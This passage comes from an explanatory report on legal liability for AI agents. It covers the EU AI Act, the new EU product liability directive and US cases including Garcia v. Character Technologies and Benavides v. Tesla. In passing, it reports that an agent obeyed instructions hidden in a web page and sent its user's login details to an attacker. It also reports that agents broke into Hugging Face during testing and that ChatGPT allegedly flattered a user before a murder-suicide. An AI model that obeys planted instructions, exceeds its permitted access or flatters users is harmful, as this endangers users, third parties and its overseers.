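Gardhouse and colleagues attribute many of these gaps to one mistake, which they call "artifact-centric governance". The Act's unit of assessment is a model or system, which must meet certain requirements. But an agent's risks depend so much on its surroundings that a company can assess the model or system properly and still miss them.

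Gardhouse and Oueslati's best evidence is Article 15, which requires a high-risk system to be accurate, robust and secure. Accuracy can be measured in a system that recognises faces, because each match is right or wrong. They contrast this with an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention, where accuracy can't be measured because no single answer is correct. The robustness requirement suits agents better, but they find that the Act concentrates on technical backups and neglects slower failures, such as an agent whose aims drift over weeks of use.

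They also point out that the Act names several familiar types of attack that high-risk systems must resist, but omits attacks in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page and tricks an agent into carrying them out. In one incident they describe, an agent sent its user's login details to an attacker. The Act's main tool for protecting people from unfair decisions is the fundamental rights impact assessment. Most private employers are exempt from it, so the logistics firm would not have to carry one out.

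Defenders of the EU AI Act have a good case that it covers AI agents, and the dispute is over whether the resulting duties are the right ones. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model. The law firm Steptoe reports in *AI Agents* that the Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient to cover agents. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents are AI systems under the Act.

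The stronger part of the reply is that the AI Act was never meant to be the only law governing conduct. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists the other laws that also apply to providers, including those on data protection, cybersecurity, online platforms and product liability, along with rules for particular sectors. Liability law, for example, covers compensation for victims. On this view, the AI Act is like the technical standards for a car, while other laws serve as the traffic code.

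This works well for the logistics firm. If its agent marks down women, the firm is liable under equality law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, which would normally include an automatic rejection for a job. Both laws apply now, a year before the AI Act's high-risk duties. Consumer law also forbids a shop to mislead its customers, even if an agent wrote the message.

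However, these laws mostly apply to the business that uses the agent, while the developer has much of the control. If the same agent misleads customers in 10,000 shops, consumer authorities can pursue each shop, but the quickest remedy would be to make the developer correct the agent once. The AI Act lets regulators require this for high-risk systems, but for an ordinary sales agent they would need to find a breach of one of the few general rules. The reply leaves this part of the criticism unanswered, but the gap could be closed without abandoning product regulation. Gardhouse and Oueslati's own immediate proposals are product rules: technical standards that deal with agents explicitly, and guidance from the AI Office for model providers.

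The other laws have the same gap for private users as the AI Act. If a private seller's agent misrepresents the condition of a second-hand bicycle, the seller is not a deployer under the AI Act. EU consumer law mainly binds traders, and the GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities. The buyer would have to rely on national contract law or on fraud law, which normally requires proof that the seller meant to deceive.

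## What must a manufacturer pay for under the EU's new product liability law?

A manufacturer must pay when a defect in its product kills or injures someone, damages their private property or destroys their private data. It need not pay for purely financial losses, such as the bill when an AI agent buys the wrong things. These rules come from Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces a directive from 1985. National governments must write them into law by 9 December 2026, and the rules cover products that companies put on the market or into service from that day.

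The AI Act lets regulators act against a company but gives victims no compensation. The directive lets victims sue the manufacturer under strict liability.

### Software as a product

Lawyers disagreed over whether software was a product under the 1985 directive. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the adopted text of the new directive, settles the question by including software in its definition of a product. Software counts whether it runs on the buyer's device or the vendor's servers, and whether or not the buyer pays for it. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

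Information is not a product, so the directive doesn't cover bad advice in an e-book. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice is a borderline case, because its vendor could argue that the information caused the harm, while the victim would blame the software. An agent that acts itself is easier to classify, because the harm comes from running the software.

The directive also exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds a free component, such as a downloaded model, into a product it sells is liable for the component's defects.

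### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. An agent that keeps choosing bad restaurants is not defective, because the test doesn't cover usefulness. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how people will foreseeably use the product and what other products they will connect to it. Listing every danger in the manual does not make an unsafe agent safe.

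Courts must also consider any ability the product has to learn after sale. According to the directive's preamble, which guides courts but does not bind them, a manufacturer that gives a product the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that nobody programmed the agent to do what it did.

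The victim still has to show a defect, and it is unclear how safe the public may expect an agent to be. The directive doesn't specify whether courts should compare the agent with a careful person, similar software or some higher standard. A better product or a later update does not by itself prove that the older version was defective. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that only the first court decisions will show when a software fault leads to compensation.

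### Who has to pay

The injured person can sue several companies:

- **The manufacturer of the whole product.** This includes a company that puts its own brand on someone else's agent.
- **The manufacturer of a defective component.** The developer of the AI model inside an agent would probably fall into this group.
- **The importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative,** if the manufacturer is outside the EU. If the EU has neither, a company that stores and dispatches the product can be liable.
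- **A distributor,** if it fails to identify one of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. The same applies to some online marketplaces.

If several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. This helps with the many-hands problem, because the victim doesn't have to work out each company's share.

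The directive also treats a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, so it covers companies that operate the products they make. If Andon Labs ran Luna's shop in Berlin and a defect in the agent led to a customer's injury, Andon Labs could be liable even though it had never sold the agent.

### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

A person or company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service commercially, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Where product safety law already defines a substantial modification, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, that definition applies. Otherwise a change is substantial if it meets two conditions:

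1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee.
2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

A firm that retrains a household agent to look after frail people and then sells it would probably meet both. It could still avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part its changes had not affected. A family that connects the agent to its boiler does not become a manufacturer, because it isn't acting commercially.

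The test is harder to apply to an agent that changes a little every day. *AI Agents Under EU Law* makes this point about a similar test in the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules. The Commission designed that test for firmware updates and separate software patches. The directive does cover AI systems that are substantially modified by continuous learning. The modified system counts as a new product from that moment, and the original manufacturer remains responsible if the change was within its control. By the same logic, a large enough update could bring an agent sold before December 2026 under the new rules.

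### One agent, three harms

Suppose that a family subscribes to an agent that runs on the vendor's servers, controls the appliances at home, organises files and shops with the family's card. It learns that the family likes hot baths and raises the water heater to a dangerous temperature, and the water scalds a guest. While freeing up storage, it deletes 20 years of family photographs. It also spends €5,000 on garden furniture that nobody wanted. If the agent is defective, the directive leads to these results:

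| Harm | Covered? | What the victim can recover |
|---|---|---|
| The scalded guest | Yes | Medical costs and lost income, plus compensation for pain if national law allows it |
| The deleted photographs | Yes | The cost of recovering or restoring them, but for sentimental value only what national law allows |
| The €5,000 of furniture | No | Nothing under the directive |

The directive helps the guest most, because the guest never bought the agent and so has no contract with its vendor. The guest may also have a claim against the heater's manufacturer, because a heater that accepts a command to produce scalding water may itself be defective.

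The family has a right to compensation for the photographs but may not receive much. If a free backup exists, the family normally has no financial loss to compensate. If the photographs are permanently lost, their value to the family is mostly sentimental. The directive also excludes data that someone uses partly for work, so a professional photographer might get nothing for a mixed archive. It excludes physical property only if the owner uses it exclusively for work.

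The €5,000 is a *pure economic loss*, meaning a loss of money that does not result from an injury or from damage to property or data. The directive covers only the types of damage it lists, and pure economic loss isn't one of them, because the directive's purpose is to protect people's health and property from unsafe products. Here nobody was hurt and the furniture is intact. The family's complaint is that the agent shops badly, which is normally a matter for contract law. Another reason to limit such claims is that one faulty forecast could lose money for thousands of investors at once.

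Excluding pure economic loss made more sense when few products could spend people's money. Vendors can use their contracts to pass these losses on to customers, because the directive forbids manufacturers to exclude liability for injury but not for pure economic loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear its AI agent's losses. Consumer law may still help the family, which can usually return goods bought online within 14 days, but that right would be no use if the agent had bought shares that then fell in value.

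### Proving the claim

The guest has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The damage is easy to prove because medical records will show the burn. To prove the defect and the causal link, the guest needs evidence that the vendor holds.

If the guest presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the vendor to disclose the relevant evidence, such as a log of the commands the agent sent to the heater. The court must keep the request proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the vendor to present technical material in an understandable form. The directive's disclosure rule applies only to the parties to the case, so if the model's developer has the important records, the guest may need to sue the developer too.

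The court must presume that the agent was defective in any of three situations:

1. The vendor fails to disclose the evidence.
2. The agent breaks a mandatory safety rule that is meant to prevent this type of harm.
3. An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes.

The rule on safety requirements links the directive to the AI Act. For example, a system without the logging that the Act requires would be presumed defective unless its maker proved otherwise. The rule will help claimants less with household agents, because most of these are not high-risk. It is debatable whether overheated water is an obvious malfunction, because the vendor could reply that the agent was following the family's habits.

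Once the guest proves a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if that kind of harm is typical of the defect, as scalding is of a heater set too high.

In AI cases, the most useful presumption applies when the guest would still find it excessively difficult to prove the claim after the disclosure, for example because the case is technically complex. The guest then only has to show that a defect is likely, or that the defect probably caused the injury, and does not have to explain how the model works. The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

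### Updates and the vendor's defences

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. This is fair to a toaster maker, which can't change the toaster after it leaves the factory.

An agent's vendor can keep changing its product after selling it. The directive therefore removes the defence that a product was safe when sold if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. If an agent heated water safely for a year until an update made it less cautious, the vendor can't use this defence. The same is true if the agent learned the dangerous setting by itself.

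A vendor is not liable if the owner fails to install a safety update that the vendor supplied. This exception hardly matters for an agent that runs on the vendor's own servers, because the owner has nothing to install. The vendor also keeps control of such an agent for as long as it runs the service.

The *development risk defence* may be more useful to AI companies. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that even the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under its control could not have revealed the defect. A vendor could argue that no test would have revealed a particular failure. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) mentions an interpretation of the product liability rules under which a chatbot's unpredictable reasoning is beyond its manufacturer's control. The preamble of the adopted text suggests otherwise, because it lists machine-learning algorithms among the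 things a manufacturer can control. If courts excused every failure that was hard to predict, the rule on unexpected behaviour would have little effect.

A manufacturer can't avoid liability by blaming a hacker if a weakness in the product let the hacker in. This should cover attacks that use instructions hidden in web pages, if the court finds the agent defective for being so easy to trick. The court can reduce the compensation if the victim was also at fault. Victims have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market.

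### Firms that use an agent unchanged

A firm that uses another company's agent under that company's brand, without substantially modifying it, is not a manufacturer. Suppose the scalding happens in a holiday flat owned by a letting company that installed the agent and ignored two complaints about the water. The guest can sue the vendor under the directive if the agent is defective. A claim against the letting company depends on national law, which the directive does not change. The guest would usually have to prove that the company was careless or broke a contract.

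If the agent meets the expected standard of safety and the company took reasonable care, the guest may get nothing from either. Someone injured by a driverless car in Germany is better off, because the car's keeper is strictly liable.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive to make such claims easier. It would have left national fault law in place but helped victims with the evidence. Under the proposal, as *Manipulation and the AI Act* describes it, a court would presume a causal link if the victim showed three things:

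1. The defendant had failed to comply with a particular EU or national law.
2. The defendant's negligence was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output.
3. The output, or the lack of one, had caused the damage.

The proposal would have only partly closed the gap, because the guest in the holiday flat would still have had to show what the letting company did wrong, though not exactly how that led the agent to overheat the water. Providers of high-risk systems would also have had to disclose documentation and logs to victims, according to *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024).

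The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally withdrew it on 6 October that year. It gave as its reason that there was "no foreseeable agreement" between the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments (quoted in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

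Members of the European Parliament were still arguing about the withdrawal in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called it "a big mistake", while Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the AI Act doesn't compensate victims. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, argued for new rules by comparing AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, but the product directive already covers that kind of harm.

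Van Sparrentak's case for extending liability to testing and development is stronger. Under the directive, a manufacturer isn't liable if it never put the product on the market or into service. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm during tests. Stanciuc mentions one such incident from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face couldn't have claimed under the directive anyway, because only human victims can.

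### Which countries are ready

Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had completed their laws by late summer 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's Bundestag passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December, five days before the deadline. Reed Smith had found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain by late summer, though some may have acted since.

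If a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, victims there can't rely directly on the directive against a private company. Courts have to interpret the existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law.

Governments may not generally make their rules stricter or more lenient than the directive, but some differences remain:

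- **Development risks.** Finland's bill does not allow the development risk defence. Germany and Hungary keep it, with exceptions for some products.
- **Difficult proof.** The Finnish and Swedish bills use milder wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for victims to benefit from that presumption. Reed Smith doubts that the directive clearly permits this.
- **Sellers.** Under Denmark's bill, a distributor would also be liable unless it proved that it was not at fault.
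- **Psychological harm.** The Dutch bill does not expressly require medical recognition of the harm, as the directive does, according to the law firm Covington (2025).

Finland's different approach could matter most for AI agents. If nobody could have discovered that the agent would learn to overheat the water, a German court could reject the guest's claim, but the vendor would still have to pay under Finland's bill.

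## Do US courts judge a machine's design or its decision?

US courts mostly judge a machine's design. Someone injured by a machine usually has to show that the manufacturer should have designed it differently or given a better warning, while someone injured by a human driver only has to show that the driver was careless. Some scholars want courts to treat driverless cars like human drivers and ask whether a careful driver would have avoided the crash.

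The United States has no equivalent of the EU's new directive. Each state has its own law on compensation for injuries, and courts still disagree about whether software is a product.

### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

State judges often follow the American Law Institute's Restatements. The one on product liability, from 1998, describes three types of defect:

- **Manufacturing defect.** The product departs from its own design, as when a car leaves the factory with a cracked brake disc. The manufacturer is liable even if it took every possible care.
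- **Design defect.** The product is what the manufacturer intended, but a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and without it the product is not reasonably safe.
- **Warning defect.** The manufacturer failed to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out that a manufacturing defect affects one unit or batch, whereas a design or warning defect affects every unit sold. Every car in a robotaxi fleet can run the same software, so a bad decision by one car will normally raise a question about the whole fleet's design. A coding error that makes the software depart from its specification is a possible exception.

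Courts use two tests for design defects, and Florida uses both. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes them. Under the *consumer-expectations test*, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the *risk-utility test*, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The 1998 Restatement favours the risk-utility test, which Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* describes as closer to negligence than to strict liability. So in many states, a victim who alleges a bad design must prove much more than the term "strict liability" suggests.

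If a robotaxi turns left across a cyclist in daylight, the consumer-expectations test is fairly easy to apply, because anyone would expect the car to see the cyclist. The risk-utility test is harder, because an expert has to propose a software change and show that it would have prevented this crash without causing worse ones elsewhere. AI developers may object that nobody can trace a particular output to a particular piece of programming, as the National Law Review notes. The system learned its behaviour from data, so there may be no faulty line of code.

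Plaintiffs can often avoid this problem by challenging a deliberate choice by the company, such as not checking users' ages or not limiting where the system works. The plaintiffs did this in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Benavides v. Tesla*, two of the most important recent cases.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, its two founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service, not a product, and that the chatbots' words were protected speech.

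The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) let most of the claims proceed. It was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it assumed Garcia's allegations were true and decided only whether they could support a legal claim.

The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, but also includes other things that people distribute and use similarly. Courts have applied this definition to software inconsistently. A California state court considered Facebook more like a service, while a federal court in the same state allowed product claims about particular social media features. A Florida trial court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product after a driver who was allegedly distracted by the app hit someone. Courts generally agree that ideas and words are not products, and have rejected claims that a violent video game inspired a crime.

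The Florida court treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia could therefore sue over the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, the chatbots' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. The court also allowed a negligence claim, because the company had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that it could control. It was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech.

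This distinction is difficult to apply to a chatbot, which can do harm almost only through words. It should be easier to apply to an AI system that acts, because when a car turns into a cyclist or an agent empties a bank account, the victim isn't complaining about an idea. A driverless car is also a physical product, whatever courts decide about its software. Whether the software is a product matters more for an agent that runs on its vendor's servers, since the vendor could argue that the agent provides a service, as an accountant or a travel agent does. If a court agreed, the victim would usually have to prove negligence instead of a defect.

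The ruling has limited weight as a precedent, and other judges do not have to follow it. The judge refused to allow an immediate appeal in July 2025, and the case later settled before any court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

### Later cases

No later ruling has settled whether AI software is a product. The cases are at different stages:

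- **Social media.** A California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features that harmed young users. The plaintiffs won on negligence, but the court would not extend product liability to the platforms, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.
- **ChatGPT in California's state courts.** In February 2026 a judge ordered the coordination of a group of lawsuits against OpenAI. The order is called Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but the name does not mean that the court has found ChatGPT to be a product. In one of the cases, *Raine v. OpenAI*, Mondaq reports that the court had not yet decided whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether there was a defect or what caused the harm.
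- **A murder-suicide.** A federal suit accuses OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to flatter a man who killed his mother and himself. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the suit while a related state case continued, and the court refused, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.
- **The shooting at Florida State University.** In October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports its argument that ChatGPT can't be a product, "much less a defective one".

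The social media verdict suggests the label may matter less than both sides assume. The jury found the companies liable for how they designed their platforms even though the court would not apply product liability. But a finding of negligent design is still a judgment about choices the company made months or years before anyone got hurt.

### The machine as a careful driver

The alternative is to judge what the machine did. If a robotaxi hit a cyclist, the court would ask whether a careful driver in the same position would have avoided the collision. If so, a company would pay, and nobody would have to propose better software.

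*The Reasonable Computer* (2018), by law professor Ryan Abbott, argues that when a machine takes over a person's role and its supplier can prove that it is safer than a reasonable person, the supplier should be liable only if the machine's act was negligent. In other cases, ordinary strict liability would apply. Abbott wants the law to encourage automation that saves lives. A taxi company that employs human drivers is liable only when they are careless, so it might keep them if a safer machine exposed it to stricter liability. As machines improve, Abbott would raise the standard from a reasonable person to a reasonable computer, and eventually judge human drivers by it too.

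William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety engineer, support a similar test. In work that includes *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023), they propose that the law recognise a "computer driver" that owes the same duty of care as a human driver, and make the manufacturer responsible when it breaches that duty. They want to spare victims the cost of proving a design defect, whereas Abbott wants to protect suppliers of safe machines from strict liability. They would also give people who share the driving with a computer at least ten seconds after a request to take over before holding them responsible.

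Widen and Koopman better describe the victim's problem, which is that product liability for a bad design isn't very strict under the risk-utility test and is expensive to prove. The *Benavides* case began in April 2021, needed expert witnesses on both sides and reached a verdict more than four years later. Such a case may be worth bringing after a death, but no lawyer would bring one for a cyclist with a broken wrist. A cyclist hit by a human driver could bring an ordinary negligence claim with a police report and a witness.

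At least one victim has sued this way. Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist, collided with a self-driving test car in San Francisco and sued General Motors in 2018, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. General Motors accepted that the car had to use reasonable care but denied that it had failed to do so. The case settled, so no court decided whether the theory was sound.

### Waymo's 18 crashes

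Waymo's safety record shows how much depends on which test a court applies. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which Fortune reported in November, found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

A court that judged the fleet's overall safety might find nothing wrong with a design that prevented 82 crashes, while one that judged conduct would ask whether a careful driver would have avoided each of the 18. Waymo would owe nothing for some of those because other people caused them, for example by driving into the back of a stationary Waymo.

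The table adds two purely illustrative assumptions: that a careful driver would have avoided 60 of the 100 human crashes and 6 of Waymo's 18, and that each injury costs $200,000.

| | Human drivers | Waymo's fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 100 | 18 |
| Crashes that a careful driver would have avoided | 60 | 6 |
| Compensation if courts judge conduct | $12 million | $1.2 million |
| Compensation if courts judge only the fleet's overall safety | Not applicable | $0 |

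Judging conduct would therefore still reward the safer fleet, which would pay a tenth as much as the human drivers and their insurers. Judging conduct would also compensate the six people whom a careful driver would not have hit, and to whom it makes no difference that the same software spared 82 other people. Courts already treat human drivers this way, since someone who runs a red light and injures a pedestrian cannot use 20 years of safe driving as a defence.

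The effect would vary by company. A robotaxi firm no longer has to insure human drivers, so it can pay the $1.2 million from those savings. A carmaker that sells driverless cars to families would take on a cost that the families' insurers used to bear, and would have to add it to the price.

### The case for judging the whole fleet

Law professor Mark Geistfeld would rely much more on the overall numbers. *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) argues that a driverless car should be judged by its system's general performance because, unlike a human driver, one system drives the whole fleet. A manufacturer's design would be reasonably safe if testing before sale showed that its cars were at least twice as safe as conventional ones. Where human drivers would have 100 crashes, this standard allows 50, so a fleet with 18 would pass easily.

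Geistfeld would still hold manufacturers strictly liable for malfunctions, including those caused by programming errors, and would require them to warn buyers about the remaining risk of a crash. An insurance premium based on the car's record could provide that warning, since people are more likely to notice a higher bill than to read a table of crash statistics.

Geistfeld's approach gives companies a measurable target. It also avoids judging crashes one at a time, which could lead a company to prevent one of the 18 crashes with a change that causes two others. For example, if a jury penalised the software for braking too late, the company might make every car brake earlier, and more of them would get hit from behind.

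But a fleet can be safer on average and still be more dangerous for one group of people. If most of the 18 crashes injured road workers, the fleet could pass Geistfeld's test while making those workers less safe than before. Waymo's fleet, for example, has a good record but has had repeated trouble with construction zones. The ordinary risk-utility test is more flexible than Geistfeld's threshold, because a victim can argue that a cheap, specific improvement would have prevented the crash, even if the overall safety record is excellent.

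### When a human is the wrong comparison

Judging conduct by a human standard also has weaknesses. A driverless car may detect a child on a dark road whom no human could have seen, then hit the child because of a planning error. The human standard would excuse the car because a careful human would have hit the child too. The design test would work better here, because an expert could show that the car had the information and the time to stop. Abbott's reasonable computer standard would also solve this, but courts would have to compare designs again to decide which computers are reasonable.

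Courts could combine the tests by using the careful driver as a minimum standard and letting victims argue for a higher one when they can prove that a better design was available. A victim with a small claim could then afford to sue. Because the car's sensors were better than human eyesight, the family of the child on the dark road would not lose.

The same approach could apply to professional work. If an AI system prescribed penicillin to a patient whose records listed an allergy to it, a court could ask whether a competent doctor would have checked the records. The comparison is easy when doctors also make the mistake and know how to avoid it. It is harder when the system relies on a pattern in thousands of records that no doctor could have found, because the court has no professional practice to compare it with.

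Language models complicate the matter because they usually choose each word partly at random, hence the title of Kannegieter's *Nondeterministic Torts*. The same question can produce a safe answer 99,999 times and a dangerous one once. The dangerous answer resembles a manufacturing defect because it is one bad item out of many, but the software followed its design, which includes the random choice. The developer could defend that design by pointing to the 99,999 safe answers, but a court judging conduct would only need to look at the answer the patient received.

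### Are the existing rules enough?

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that questions about AI in cars, hospitals and homes are of the same kind that courts have answered for centuries. Product liability covers accidents that result from flawed design, programming or instructions, and negligence covers those caused by a human driver's mistake in a partly automated car.

The argument depends on tracing each accident to one of those causes. Shrestha, in *Nature, Nurture, or Neither*, doubts that this is always possible. The paper distinguishes harm that results from human design, such as a flaw in the code, from harm that results from an AI system's own judgment. In the second case, people influenced the system, for instance by training it, but did not design the particular decision.

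Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, are more optimistic about tort law, the law on compensation for wrongs. They criticise other scholars for giving up over the "black-box" problem, the difficulty of finding out what an AI system did and how, or for addressing AI harms only piecemeal. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued that few approaches are as promising as product liability, because it focuses on defects in the products themselves. The black-box problem is a stronger objection to judging design than to judging conduct, since camera footage, for example, may show that a car ran a red light even if nobody can explain why.

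Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of negligence for companies that develop and release general AI models. Under this standard, courts would judge the company's own care, such as whether it tested the model properly before release, and not whether the machine acted as a careful person would. A careful company can still release a system that later makes a careless-looking decision. If courts judged only the company's care, the victim would get nothing from the developer and would have to seek compensation from whoever was using the system.

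### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to divide the blame between a careless driver and a defective machine. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. The system limited the car to 45 mph on this kind of road, but McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph.

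McGee then dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not sound a warning or apply the emergency brakes. It went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo suffered serious injuries.

McGee admitted looking away and accepted that stopping at the sign was the driver's job, but had also expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. In three months, Autopilot had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. McGee often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers use it on ordinary two-lane roads like this one.

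The judge dismissed the claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation before trial, and left the design and warning claims to the jury. The warning claim survived partly because owners might struggle to find Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen, as Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, reported. On design, the victims argued that the car should have had three features:

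1. A block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads.
2. A camera to check that the driver was paying attention.
3. Automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

The jury therefore judged McGee by what a careful driver would have done and Tesla by what it had built, but had to divide responsibility between them in a single set of percentages. In August 2025 it found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

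### The damages

The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million, roughly $59 million for Benavides Leon's death and $70 million for Angulo's injuries. Tesla owed only its 33% share of these losses, or $42.6 million. Of that, $19.5 million was for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla did not have to pay the share of about $86 million assigned to McGee, who was not a defendant.

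The jury added $200 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, bringing the total to $242.6 million. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes suggestions at the trial that Tesla had deleted data about the crash.

The punitive award is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation, and its size is one of the main issues on appeal. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that Florida law allows no punitive damages in this case, and otherwise limits them to three times the compensation actually awarded against Tesla. It also argued that the US Constitution limits them to an amount equal to that compensation. The results would be:

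| Decision on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| The award stands | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| At most three times Tesla's share | $127.8 million | $170.4 million |
| No more than Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $85.2 million |
| None | $0 | $42.6 million |

If a court calculated the limit from the full $129 million instead of Tesla's share, the limit would be three times that sum, or $387 million, and the court would have no reason to cut the award.

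### The appeal

In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July several outside groups asked that court to reverse the judgment. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, reduce the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

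The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, argues that the three missing features were not standard in 2019 and that ordinary buyers would not have expected them. It adds that braking for obstacles outside the lane would make cars stop for dangers that don't exist, and that companies will avoid new safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for omitting others.

The point about braking is fair, because a sudden stop can cause a crash. It doesn't apply to the block on unsuitable roads, since Tesla's manual told drivers not to use automatic steering there. The technology was also available in a system General Motors had sold since 2017, which worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. Tesla has a stronger argument on causation, because McGee was pressing the accelerator and might have dropped the phone and missed the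 stop sign in any car. The victims' own experts accepted that this was possible.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver 67% responsible. But the driver's share already reduced the compensation that Tesla owes. Whether Tesla deserves punishment depends on its own conduct, and a company can behave very badly even if it causes only a third of the harm.

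The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August, and the court does not seem to have ruled by early December. The court's decision will not permanently settle Florida's rules on defects, because it is a federal court applying state law and the Florida Supreme Court could later disagree.

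## When does the firm that uses an agent answer for what it does?

A firm has to pay for harm its AI agent causes if the firm itself was careless, and often if the agent misled someone on its behalf. It is much less clear whether a careful firm has to pay, the way a careful employer has to pay for an employee's mistake. Product liability covers the company that made the agent, so a claim against the firm that uses it needs another basis.

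### Careless choice and supervision

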